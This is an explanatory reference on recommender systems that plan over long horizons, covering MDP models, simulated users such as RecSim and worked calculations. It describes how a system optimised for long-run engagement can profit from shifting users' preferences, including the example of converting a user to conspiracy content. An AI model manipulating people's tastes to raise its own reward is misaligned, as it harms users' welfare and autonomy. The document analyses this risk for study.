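# Recommender systems that shift user preferences: how non-myopic ranking works, how it is simulated, and why it raises concern

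## Recommenders, users who change, and short-sighted ranking

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, such as videos on YouTube, songs on Spotify, or posts on a social network. Most systems rank items by the person's predicted immediate response, for example the probability of a click. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that designers usually assume people's tastes and opinions stay the same whatever the system shows them.

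That assumption is convenient but probably false. People pick up new subjects, get bored with old ones and become more fixed in their views, and what they have been watching is plausibly part of the reason. A preference shift is any change in a user's preferences over time, whatever its cause. If some shifts happen in response to recommendations, then today's ranking affects what the user will prefer next month, and a system built to maximise long-run reward can increase that reward by causing certain shifts.

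### One visit, step by step

A recommender's catalogue is usually far too large to score in full each time a person opens the app. YouTube held on the order of a hundred million videos when Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) described its recommender in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. A first stage that uses little compute, called the candidate generator, therefore cuts the catalogue to a pool of a few hundred items that roughly fit the user. On X, formerly Twitter, the pool is about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report this figure in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which traces a post through the code that the company released in 2025.

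A second model, the ranker, predicts how this user would respond to each candidate. In the code that Bekavac and Mayer read, it produces 15 probabilities per post. The description that X (2026) published with a newer version of its ranker also lists 15, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, following its author, and muting, blocking or reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

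score = Σ weight_i × P(action_i)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post likely to provoke them sinks.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes the probabilities in that sum as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The weights it gives for X are 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. A post with a 20% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 0.2% of a reply scores 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.027 = 0.137. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a repost and 1% of a reply scores 0.050 + 0.010 + 0.135 = 0.195. The second post ranks higher, though it is half as likely to be liked, because the platform counts a reply as worth 27 likes. That ratio matches documentation from 2023, but the current values are unknown. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all set to 0.0 by default,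 with the real values stored elsewhere.

On X, filters remove duplicates and stale posts before scoring, and spam or violent posts after it. The highest-scoring items that remain form the slate, the set of items shown to the user at one time. The system logs the slate, what the user picks, if anything, and how they respond (for example, how long they watch). Engineers periodically retrain the ranker on those logs and deploy the new version, so one month's recommendations supply the training data for the next. The data also reflects any change in the user during that time, but the logs don't show whether earlier recommendations caused it.

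### What engagement shows, and what it leaves hidden

Engagement is the observable use of content, such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Companies optimise for it partly because they can measure it and partly because they can sell it. A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute says platforms tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because advertisers will pay for the attention these figures represent. The same figures are known to be biased as evidence of what people want. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views over-represent fast, emotional reactions, so a model trained on them learns mostly about those reactions.

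A user's engagement depends on their latent state, meaning whatever drives their behaviour but can't be observed directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of Alice and Bob, two students who have just joined a platform. Both were shown the same three articles on student politics and clicked on all of them. Alice clicked because she likes politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Their logs are identical, but an article on federal politics is a good next recommendation only for Alice.

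At least three things in the latent state can move, and they need not move together.

Interests are the topics and styles that currently attract a person. Many models represent them as a list of numbers, one per topic, and score an item by multiplying each of the person's numbers by the item's number for the same topic and adding the results. For someone with 0.8 for cooking and −0.2 for politics, a pure cooking clip scores 0.8 and a clip that is half cooking and half politics scores 0.3. Interests are roughly what modellers mean by the unqualified word "preferences", the part of the latent state that determines which items a user chooses now. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) state in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that preferences in this sense are one component of a larger internal state.

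A user's satisfaction with a service is separate from their interests. A football fan can get sick of an app that keeps recommending bad football videos and still love football. In Ie and colleagues' simulation, users choose videos based on their interests, but their satisfaction afterwards depends on the video's quality, which they discover only by watching.

Considered preferences are the ones a person endorses on reflection. They can differ from what the person clicks on, since many people click on outrage but would rather not. *Compass* (2026) presents a tool that lets users write down their considered preferences while they scroll, partly because behavioural signals can gradually steer a feed away from them. For preferences that change over time, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a measure called reflective endorsement, which is how much a person, judging by the preferences they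 hold at the end, still supports the path that led there. The measure is less convincing if the recommendations helped to form those final preferences.

A click log doesn't show why a user's clicks changed. More clicks on political videos might reflect a new interest in politics, more trust in the app's suggestions, or a week when little else on the app was interesting.

### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

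To reason about anything beyond the next click, researchers usually write recommendation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a general model of choices made one after another. It has five ingredients:

- a state s, which describes the user's situation, in practice mostly a summary of past recommendations and responses;
- an action A, here the slate;
- a reward R(s, A), the expected engagement with that slate;
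- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, A), which give the chance that the user is in state s′ afterwards;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much future reward counts.

"Markov" means the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. The state s must therefore include anything in the user's history that matters for that prediction.

A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a slate to each state. Its value from state s onwards is

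V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words: the reward now, plus the discounted expected value of wherever the user ends up. The long-term value (LTV) of showing one particular slate A, and following π after that, has the same form:

Q^π(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, A) V^π(s′).

The discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. With γ = 0.99, a click ten steps from now counts for about 0.90 of a click today. With γ = 0.9, it counts for about 0.35. With γ = 0, it counts for nothing, and the second term disappears, leaving only R(s, A). A recommender that ranks this way is myopic, meaning that it chooses the slate with the highest immediate expected reward and ignores later effects. A non-myopic recommender has γ above zero and chooses the slate with the highest expected sum of immediate and discounted future reward.

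A ranker that is myopic in this sense can still be a very large neural network that predicts the next click accurately, but it does not use P(s′ | s, A), the term that describes how a recommendation changes the user.

Engineers have to estimate that term. Reinforcement learning (RL) methods improve a policy using records of states, actions, rewards and next states, without requiring the transition probabilities in advance. Ie and colleagues used one such method to replace the myopic engagement score in a live test on YouTube.

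The MDP as written has an obvious gap, which is Alice and Bob. If s is only a summary of the click history, the two students are in the same state, and the model must give them the same future. The repair is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which the true user state is hidden and the recommender receives only signals of it. Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *RECSIM*, a platform for building simulated users, treat every user as a separate POMDP. Write z for the hidden state, c for the user's choice and H for the history of observable events. One step of their model then has three main parts:

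- the recommender picks a slate using only the available items and H;
- the user picks from the slate with probability P(c | A, z), which can depend on everything in z;
- the hidden state moves to z′ with probability P(z′ | z, A, c).

The signals can be very poor. A listener turns off a song, and the log cannot distinguish dislike from a ringing doorbell.

Working systems usually compromise by using a rich summary of the history in place of z. This works to the extent that users with the same summary behave alike. But a recommender without access to z can still affect it and gain reward by doing so. If some early slates tend to precede higher reward later, a learning method can pick up the pattern from the records alone, without an explicit account of what changed in the person.

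### How a user chooses from a slate

The remaining piece is the choice itself. A common assumption is the conditional logit model, long familiar in economics and marketing. Each item j has a utility u_j for the user, a number for its appeal, and the probability that the user picks j from slate A is

P(j | A) = exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_l),

with the sum over all items l on the slate. Modellers normally add a "null item" that stands for choosing nothing.

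Suppose a slate holds a cooking video with utility 1.0, a football video with utility 0.5 and the null item with utility 0. The exponentials are 2.718, 1.649 and 1, which sum to 5.367. Dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities:

| Item | Utility | exp(utility) | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking video | 1.0 | 2.718 | 50.6% |
| Football video | 0.5 | 1.649 | 30.7% |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.000 | 18.6% |

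Items compete, so the user would be more likely to choose the football video if it appeared next to a weaker rival. Adding the same amount to all three utilities would not change the chance of choosing each option.

The choice model also connects single items to long-term value. Ie and colleagues, in their work on slates, make two assumptions: the user consumes at most one item per slate, and both the reward and the change in the user depend only on the item consumed. The long-term value of a slate is then a weighted average,

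Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i),

where Q̄(s, i) is the long-term value of item i given that the user consumes it. A myopic ranker computes the same average with the immediate reward R(s, i) in place of Q̄(s, i). Under these assumptions, an item that the user scrolls past has no effect on the user at all. The authors admit that this is a simplification, since a thumbnail or headline can arouse curiosity without a click. For news headlines I would expect it to be worse than that, but it keeps the mathematics manageable.

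### When recommendations change what the reward depends on

Now suppose the user's taste for football grows, raising the football video's utility from 0.5 to 1.0, while the slate stays the same. The chance that the user picks nothing falls from 18.6% to 15.5%, so the platform gains about three extra clicks per hundred slates for as long as the new taste lasts. If earlier recommendations produced that taste, these extra clicks are part of their value to the system. A recommendation whose value to the system lies partly in how it changes the user's latent state is a nudge.

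This raises the central question of what happens when recommendations change the user state on which the reward depends. Carroll and colleagues observe that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes yield more engagement than lukewarm ones. A system that maximises long-run engagement therefore has an incentive to shift users towards the easier ones. Standard engagement metrics don't penalise this shift. Carroll and colleagues note that a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still perform well on these metrics as long as the user stayed engaged.

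In this research, "higher-value" normally means higher reward to the system, which may or may not mean better for the user. For example, Kostas, Thomas and Theocharous (2021), in *Edge-Compatible Reinforcement Learning for Recommendations*, built a simulator in which one variable represents some aspect of the user's internal state and certain recommendations increase it. They suggest that the increase might represent "nudging the user's interests towards higher-value types of documents". The value in their simulator is a relevance grade from 0 to 4, which the system collects as reward, so the phrase does not necessarily describe an improvement in taste. They add that the same variable could equally represent trust in the recommender, and the equations would not change.

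Ie and colleagues take a more favorable view in their slate paper: long-term value reflects engagement, and engagement reflects some form of satisfaction. Engagement surely does reflect satisfaction sometimes, but *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a case where it did not. Their audit of Twitter compared the engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected for them.

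## Why a one-step ranker passes up a nudge that pays later

A nudge often lowers the recommender's reward at first, because the item that changes the user in a way that raises later reward may not be the one the user is most likely to click now. A myopic ranker never gives up immediate reward for more reward later. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes myopic ranking as common in the industry.

### The condition for a nudge

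Take the simplest slate, a single item a. A non-myopic ranker picks the item with the largest

R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

where E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the user's next state if the system makes the best choice at every later step.

Call the myopic choice g and some other item n. The non-myopic system prefers n when

γ (E[V(s′) | n] − E[V(s′) | g]) > R(s, g) − R(s, n).

The left side is the discounted gain in future value from showing n instead of g. The right side is the immediate reward the ranker gives up by doing so, which can't be negative because g has the highest immediate reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls this sacrifice the opportunity cost of influence. With γ = 0 the left side is zero, so the ranker never shows an item with a lower immediate reward than g, however much future reward that item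 would bring.

The left side can also be positive when nobody's tastes change. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user, who stay as long as they like what they are shown. Both types like category 2 about 80% of the time. The first type likes category 1 95% of the time and the second type only 10%, an average of 52.5%. A myopic ranker therefore always shows category 2, and each user likes 4.01 recommendations on average before leaving. Always showing category 1 raises that average to 9.55, because the first type stays for a long time while the second leaves almost at once. The paper proves that for any factor, however large, there is a case in which the best policy outperforms a myopic ranker by at least that factor.

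So a system that gives up clicks now isn't necessarily changing what people want. A case small enough to solve by hand can show how the condition applies to a user whose preferences do change.

### A worked example with five interactions

Kostas and colleagues built their small simulator from MSLR-WEB10K, a collection of 10,000 search queries that Microsoft (2010) released for research on ranking. Each query comes with a set of web pages graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (perfectly relevant). The grades come from an old labelling set for Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

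A session in the simulator lasts five interactions. At each one, the program draws a random query and offers the system five documents, chosen so that their grades vary as much as possible. The system recommends one document and receives its grade as the reward.

The user also has an internal state, a number that starts each session at 0. Whenever the system recommends a document graded 0 or 1, the simulator adds 0, 0.4 or 0.8 to this number, each with equal probability. Once the number reaches 0.8, the simulator multiplies every reward by ten until the session ends.

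Working backwards from the last interaction gives the best policy. The table is this reference's own calculation, not a result from the paper. It assumes that all five grades are available at every interaction, the multiplier starts at the interaction after the state reaches 0.8, γ = 1, and the system has access to the user state.

| Interactions left | Value from state 0 | Value from state 0.4 | Value from state 0.8 or more | Best document from state 0 |
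|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 40 | grade 4 |
| 2 | 17 | 29 | 80 | grade 1 |
| 3 | 43 | 64 | 120 | grade 1 |
| 4 | 76.7 | 102.3 | 160 | grade 1 |
| 5 | 114 | 141.8 | 200 | grade 1 |

With one interaction left, there are no later rewards to consider, so grade 4 is best in every state. With two left and the state at 0, showing grade 4 twice gives a total reward of 8. Showing grade 1 first gives 1 now and leaves the user at 0, 0.4 or 0.8, whose values in the first row are 4, 4 and 40. Their average is 16, so the total is 17. In terms of the condition above, the nudge raises future value by 12 (from 4 to 16) and lowers the immediate reward by 3 (from 4 to 1). Each later row is computed from the one above it in the same way.

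A myopic ranker shows grade 4 five times and earns 20. The best policy shows grade 1 until the state reaches 0.8, then switches to grade 4, and earns 114 in expectation. Individual sessions vary widely around that average. In a third of them, the first nudge is enough and the total is 161. In another third, it takes two nudges and the total is 122. In about 6% of sessions, four nudges in a row fail and the total is 8, less than half the myopic ranker's 20.

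When the policy should switch depends on the user state. If the system can't observe that state and has to infer it from the rewards it receives, the best expected total falls to about 94.7. That is still nearly five times the myopic total, so hiding the user state does not remove the incentive to nudge.

Kostas and colleagues also built a milder version from a second dataset, MQ2008. Its grades run from 0 to 2, only documents graded 0 raise the user state, and the multiplier is five. Under the same assumptions, the best policy earns about 28, compared with 10 for always showing the most relevant document.

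### How the horizon decides

A multiplier of ten is large enough that nudging is worthwhile whenever at least one later interaction remains. With a multiplier of two, it depends on how much of the session is left. In the next table, also this reference's own calculation, the user is at state 0 and the system makes the best choices after the first one. The last column gives the multiplier above which starting with a nudge is the better choice.

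| Interactions left | Total if grade 4 comes first | Total if grade 1 comes first | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 6.3 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.7 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 16 | 17.8 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 21.8 | 24.9 | 1.50 |

Starting to nudge a user in state 0 is worthwhile only if at least four interactions remain. A user who has already reached 0.4 is worth nudging with three left, because the remaining step is more likely to succeed. Over the full session, the best policy scores about 24.9, compared with 20 for always showing grade 4.

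The user responds the same way in every row. The rows differ only in how many later rewards the system counts, which engineers choose when they set the session length or the discount factor, γ. Lowering γ has much the same effect as shortening the session. At the start of a five-interaction session with a multiplier of ten, nudging gives a higher discounted total reward as long as γ is above roughly 0.2. With a multiplier of two, γ has to be above about 0.74.

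Real effects on users are presumably far weaker than a doubling of all later rewards, but real users also come back more than five times. Suppose a change in the user costs the system C once and then adds g to the reward at every later interaction. Over H interactions, the change pays when

(H − 1) g > C.

If the interactions go on indefinitely and the system discounts them, the condition becomes γ > C / (C + g). With C = 3, as in the simulator, and a tiny gain of g = 0.05, the change is worthwhile if more than 60 interactions follow, or if γ is above about 0.984 in the discounted case. Someone who opens an app four times a day passes 60 interactions in a little over two weeks. A system that optimises over months can therefore benefit from lasting changes that are too small to matter within a single visit.

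The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a starker example. A system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Bob at first rates the content at −100, but one exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every further showing at +100. One showing therefore totals −100 and two total zero, and over any longer horizon the policy with the highest total reward converts him. The total scores each showing by Bob's opinion at the time, so his original objection counts only once.

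They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of preferences, where the change is certain to work and can't be undone. If the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, the change is optimal over a long enough horizon, because the reward lost at first is finite while the gain keeps growing.

A short horizon isn't always safer. A longer one can reveal harms that a short one misses, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait, and short-sighted systems can still shift users without giving up any immediate reward. In the simulator, for example, if a query offers only documents graded 0 and 1, a myopic ranker shows the one graded 1 because nothing better is available, and may push up the user state by accident.

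### Why a myopic ranker's logs contain little evidence

A myopic ranker in this simulator generates almost no data about nudging because it shows grade 4 whenever it can. Accidents aside, its logs don't record what happens after a grade 1, the user stays at state 0, and the tenfold rewards never appear. Engineers who searched those logs for a better policy would find no sign of one, and collecting more sessions of the same kind wouldn't help.

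Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) explain in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that this requires overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Without overlap, a standard estimate that reweights the logged rewards leaves out whatever the missing actions would have earned. More data reduces the estimate's random error but not this bias. Their analysis covers single decisions. The requirement is harder to meet for a nudge, because the logs must contain both the unusual recommendation and enough of what followed.

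Ie and colleagues point out that if users never select an item under the current policy, its long-term value can't be learned from the data. The usual remedy is to show some items at random. Suppose the ranker in the simulator picks one of the five documents at random 5% of the time. It would then show a document of grade 0 or 1 in 2% of interactions, and about 2.7% of sessions would reach the multiplier with at least one interaction left. A tenfold jump in reward would stand out even in so few sessions. If the nudge raised later clicks by only 1% or 2%, ordinary variation between users could easily hide the effect.

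Random recommendations also cost clicks, and a company that judges its ranker by immediate engagement will see that cost first.

### Why better click prediction doesn't help

The myopic ranker in the worked example has every document's grade and predicts immediate reward perfectly, but it still earns only 20. Even if it also learned that rewards are ten times higher once the user state reaches 0.8, it would choose the same documents, because the multiplier applies equally to every grade and grade 4 remains the highest. A more accurate estimate of R(s, a) would not change its choices, because it selects documents without considering the next state.

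Phone notifications are a simpler example of the same thing. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) considers a system whose reward is the user opening a notification. With γ = 0, the best policy is to send every one, because a notification that is sent has some chance of being opened and one that isn't has none. If engineers improve the model and its estimate of that chance falls from 2% to 0.4%, the system still sends the notification. Withholding it could be the better choice only if the objective included later effects, such as users switching notifications off.

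Evidence from a large music dataset is consistent with this. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) trained two recommenders with the same architecture, data and computing budget. One was trained to predict the next recommended track in the logs, and the other to maximise reward over a whole listening session, with γ = 0.9, where a like counted for 1 and playing a full track for 0.1. The predictor placed the logged track among its top 100 suggestions slightly more often (31.5% of the time against 30.9%), but its estimated reward per session was about 4% lower (0.605 against 0.631). These are offline estimates that rely partly on a model of how listeners respond, and the higher reward may come from a better sequence of songs rather than any change in taste.

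A further experiment added a search to a model trained only on tracks that users had liked or finished, without changing the model itself. Before each recommendation, the program simulated several possible runs of eight tracks and played the first track of the best run. With enough simulated runs, the model's predicted session reward matched that of the recommender trained for long-run reward. The same feedback model chose the runs and scored them, so this isn't independent evidence that listeners would be happier. But it shows that looking ahead can change a recommender's predicted session reward without retraining it.

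The standard tests don't detect this difference. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) found 24 papers from major conferences that tested sequential recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on fixed datasets. Of these, 22 checked whether the model gave a high rank to the item the user interacted with next. This test doesn't measure a recommendation's later effects on the user. It also favours policies that resemble the one that produced the data, so a system that had learned to use a nudge to increase long-term reward could score worse for doing so.

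### What the simulator leaves out

Kostas and colleagues were studying distributed learning, not manipulation. They wanted to train a recommender whose parts run on servers in different places and sometimes fail to respond in time. They added the user state, adapting an idea from Ie and colleagues' 2019 simulation, to give their algorithm a problem in which myopic choices are not the best ones. Their experiments measure how well the algorithm learns as the network becomes less reliable.

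This may be why they leave the meaning of the user state so open. They suggest that it could represent a taste for higher-value documents, trust in the system, or the advantages of more diverse recommendations. Diversity fits the rule fairly well, since an off-topic result might broaden what a person looks for next. Trust fits less well, because it is hard to see why irrelevant results would make anyone trust a search engine more.

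The choice of reading matters because no term in the reward measures the user's welfare. The reward also inflates relevance, since the simulator multiplies a page's grade of 4 by ten to get 40.

The best policy shows an average of about 2.1 documents of grade 1 per session, each in place of a grade 4, so without the multiplier the grades that the user receives add up to about 13.6 instead of 20. The system's expected reward is 114 whatever the multiplier represents. If it represents real enjoyment, the user has given up a little relevance for a large benefit, but if it represents a habit, or trust that the system hasn't earned, the user has received worse search results and nothing in return.

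## Simulated users whose interests move

The user in Kostas and colleagues' simulator has a single hidden number, which has no effect until it reaches 0.8. Kostas and colleagues got the idea from a more detailed 2019 simulation by Ie and colleagues, in which users have limited time and twenty interests, any of which can rise or fall when they read or watch something.

### The parts of a user simulator

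A user simulator is a program that stands in for users and returns their choices and changes of state. It normally has five parts:

- an item model, which sets what is available and the features of each item, such as topic, length and quality;
- a user state, for example interests, satisfaction and remaining time;
- a choice model, which gives the probability that the user picks each item on a slate, or none;
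- a state update, which changes the user after each choice;
- a stopping rule, which ends the session.

RecSim, a platform Ie and colleagues built for writing such simulations, samples a user and a set of candidate items, and the recommender chooses a slate from those items. The user's response updates the user state and goes back to the recommender, which can learn from it. This repeats until the session ends, and then RecSim samples a new user.

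The recommender has no access to the update rule and must learn its effects from the rewards. A researcher can run the same simulated user through two policies and compare the outcomes, which nobody can do with a real person.

### Twenty topics and 200 units of time

Ie and colleagues tested their slate method in what is usually called the interest-evolution environment. Each document belongs to one of 20 topics. Fourteen topics are low in quality, with averages spread evenly from −3 to 0, and six are high, with averages from 0 to 3. The quality of each document varies around its topic's average.

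Each user starts with an interest in every topic, a random number between −1 (completely uninterested) and 1 (fully interested). The program draws these numbers independently, so at the start there is no link between what people like and what is good. At each step it draws ten candidate documents, and the recommender shows three. The user picks one by interest, or picks nothing, and the document's quality alone determines their satisfaction afterwards. The recommender has an easier job than a real one, because it observes both the documents' quality and the user's interests. It can't observe how much time the user has left.

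Every user has a budget of 200 units of time. A document takes 4 units and an ignored slate takes 0.5. After each document, the user gets back

bonus = (0.9 / 3.4) × 4 × quality,

or about 1.06 units per point of quality. A document of quality 3 therefore uses up only 0.8 units in the end, and one of quality 0 uses the full 4. For a document of quality −3 the bonus is negative, and the total cost is 7.2. The session ends when the budget runs out.

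The recommender gets the same immediate reward for a click whether the document is good or bad. Quality only affects how many more documents the user will have time for, so considering it does not help a myopic ranker, which maximizes only immediate reward.

### How interests move, and a misprint

Consuming a document also changes the user's interest in its topic. In the rule Ie and colleagues describe, neutral interests move more than entrenched ones. The parameter y = 0.3 sets how far an interest moves, as a fraction of the distance to the end of the scale. A current interest I rises with probability (I + 1)/2 and falls otherwise, so users tend to become more fixed in what they already like or dislike.

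The formula printed for the size of the change doesn't match this description:

Δ = (−y|I| + y) × (−I).

The formula gives no change at I = 0, where the change should be largest. At I = 0.5 it gives −0.075, so an update meant to raise the interest lowers it to 0.425. The same formula appears in the RecSim paper and in *A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* (2021), a later study that used the platform.

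*Batch-Constrained Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Session-based Recommendation* (2020), which used the released environment with its default settings, gives a version that works:

Δ = (−y|I| + y) × (1 − I).

For a user with an interest of 0.5 in cooking, the first bracket is 0.15 and the second is 0.5, so the change is 0.075. After a cooking video, the interest has a 75% chance of rising to 0.575 and a 25% chance of falling to 0.425. The next table applies both formulas to other starting points. Its averages follow from the formulas and don't appear in either paper.

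| Interest before | Size of change | Chance of a rise | Average change | Average change, misprinted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 25% | −0.113 | −0.038 |
| −0.2 | 0.288 | 40% | −0.058 | −0.010 |
| 0 | 0.300 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.192 | 60% | +0.038 | −0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 75% | +0.038 | −0.038 |

Under the working formula, a recommender can strengthen a mild liking by showing more of the same topic. It is much less able to reduce a dislike, because each document the user consumes on that topic is more likely to deepen the dislike than lessen it. Under the misprinted formula, interests would decline on average from every starting point except 0 and the two ends of the scale, where they would not change. The published results do not establish which formula the 2019 experiments used.

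### Results for 5,000 simulated users

Ie and colleagues trained several recommenders in this environment and tested each on 5,000 simulated users. The best one used SlateQ, their method for learning the long-term value of individual items, and searched for the best possible slate at every step.

| Policy | Average return per session | Gain over random | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | – | −0.59 |
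| Myopic | 166.3 | 4.5% | −0.54 |
| Best non-myopic | 174.6 | 9.7% | −0.31 |

The best policy scored 8.3 units higher than the myopic one. If each document earns a reward of 4, the default in the released environment, that is about two extra documents per session, or 5% more. Average quality improved more noticeably but stayed below zero, so even under the best policy a typical document took more than 4 units of the user's time.

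Recommending better documents did not guarantee a higher return. In a separate comparison, a cruder method that learned a value for each whole slate reached slightly higher quality than a version of SlateQ (−0.51 against −0.53) but a lower return (164.2 against 170.7). Ie and colleagues attributed the lower return to a poor trade-off between quality and users' interests.

### Longer sessions or changed interests?

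Two effects could have produced the gain. The recommender may have shown better documents, which use up less of the budget and make the session longer. Or it may have moved users' interests towards the better topics, so that they chose better documents later. Only the second is a preference shift. The tables report return and quality, which either effect could raise, so they don't show whether users' interests moved.

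In the RecSim paper, Ie and colleagues write that users' interests shift to higher-quality topics if the recommender learns which topics have more long-term value, but they give no figures. They could easily have measured the shift by recording each user's interests at the start and end of a session, or by rerunning the experiment with y = 0, which freezes interests. RecSim allows users who never change, so the second test needs no new software.

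At a reward of 4 per document, the published numbers imply that users consumed about 41.6 documents under the myopic policy and 43.7 under the best one. If the quality column describes the documents they consumed, those documents used up about 190 and 189 of the 200 units, respectively. The rest went on ignored slates, roughly 20 under the myopic policy and 23 under the best one. So users consumed more documents under the best policy because each one took less time, not because they clicked more readily.

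Showing better documents seems the easier way to achieve that. The three best of ten random candidates would average about +1.2 in quality, far above the −0.31 that the best policy reached, and no one's interests would have to change. Under the printed rules, always showing those three would also produce much longer sessions than any in the table, so the learned policies were probably far from optimal.

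Interests move slowly. Under the working formula, the average rise is at most about 0.044 per document, and a session has only about 44 documents to spread over 20 topics. A policy could still beat that average by detecting which interests happened to rise and raising them further.

*A Load Balanced Recommendation Approach* offers some indirect evidence that large gains are possible in this kind of environment with little or no contribution from changing tastes. Its simulated users ignore half of all slates regardless of what is on them, so their interests affect only which document they choose from the other half. The average reward reached about 450 when the recommender strongly favoured documents of quality above 2, compared with about 185 when it favoured nearly everything above −2. However, this recommender could pick from 10,000 documents instead of ten, which makes high-quality documents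 much easier to find.

The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that planning ahead improves a recommender's performance in this environment, but weak evidence that it does so by changing what users want.

### What a simulation can show when its designer wrote in the effect

Ie and colleagues built RecSim so that researchers could isolate one feature of user behaviour and test whether an algorithm could handle it. They didn't intend it as a realistic model of people or expect anyone to deploy a policy trained in it, and they advised against using its bundled environments as general benchmarks. They also hoped that companies would use simplified user models to share what they had observed without releasing anyone's data.

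RecSim's successor, RecSim NG, keeps this approach. Mladenov and Hsu (2021) include an example in which a user's interests move towards items of positive quality and away from items of negative quality. In the older interest-evolution environment, the direction of a change depends on what the user already likes, so showing an excellent documentary to someone who dislikes documentaries will probably reduce their interest further. Under the RecSim NG rule, the same documentary would increase their interest. A recommender could therefore lead users to better topics much more reliably under the newer rule, because the designer made a different assumption about how people's interests change.

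*Proactive Recommendation with Iterative Preference Guidance* (2024) studies recommenders that steer users on purpose, and its simulated users are even easier to move. The user's tastes and each item are each represented by a list of ten numbers. Whenever the user responds well to an item, the program replaces the user's list with 80% of the old list plus 20% of the item's. Three good responses to similar items close about half of the original gap between the user's list and theirs, and ten close nearly 90%. The program also simulates boredom, which counteracts this shift. If at least five of the last ten clicked items belong to one category, the program cuts the user's taste for that category by a fifth.

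SARDINE, a simulator that Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues released in 2024, also has hand-written rules for boredom and for how items influence tastes, which researchers can switch on or off. With RECGym, researchers supply the rule themselves. Its SCOPE-RL documentation, *A Python-based configurative simulation environment for recommender systems*, includes a template for a custom simulated user, with a function called "user_preference_dynamics" for the designer to fill in.

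These simulations cannot show that recommendations change real people's preferences, because their designers program the change in. If a designer specifies that each liked item moves a user's interests a fifth of the way toward that item, a shift in the simulated users' tastes confirms only that the code works.

The designer specifies how simulated users respond to recommendations, but the algorithm learns its own policy. A simulation can therefore show whether a system rewarded only for engagement will learn to increase it by changing users' interests, how much data that takes, and whether a myopic system would fail to learn the same strategy. These findings about algorithms apply to real platforms to the extent that real users resemble the simulated ones.

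Simulations can also refute general claims. For example, one simulation in which a recommender trained on clicks learned to change users' tastes would disprove the claim that such recommenders can never learn to do this, however artificial the simulated users were.

Simulation results are more convincing when they hold under different assumptions. Ie and colleagues varied the choice model. They trained SlateQ on the assumption that users compare all the items on a slate, then tested it on users who look down the list from the top and pay less attention to each successive item. The best policy still beat the myopic one, by 167.6 to 163.6. They report no similar test of the rule that moves interests, the assumption that matters most for preference shifts. The RecSim and RecSim NG rules differ so much that changing the rule could well change the result.

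### Fitting the rule to logs

One remedy is to estimate the rule for how interests change from records of real behaviour. Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2020) gave RecSim NG tools for learning the parameters of a user model from data. These tools don't guarantee a realistic simulation, because the designer still chooses the form of the model. Some models leave out preference change altogether. For example, users have fixed interests in the demonstration in Google's *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (2021).

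Simulations often use data to set users' initial tastes but not to determine how those tastes change. RecLab, the set of simulated environments in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020), is an example. One environment takes its users' and items' characteristics from MovieLens 100K, a public collection of film ratings, but the users' tastes stay fixed. In other environments, a hand-written rule shifts users' tastes, and a second rule lowers a user's ratings after too many items on one topic.

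KuaiSim, released in 2023, relies more on data. Its developers trained a model on logs from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, to predict how a user will respond given their profile and recent history. Each video the simulated user watches becomes part of that history, so the predicted responses change as the session goes on. Preference change comes from whatever patterns link earlier viewing to later viewing in the logs, rather than from a separate equation.

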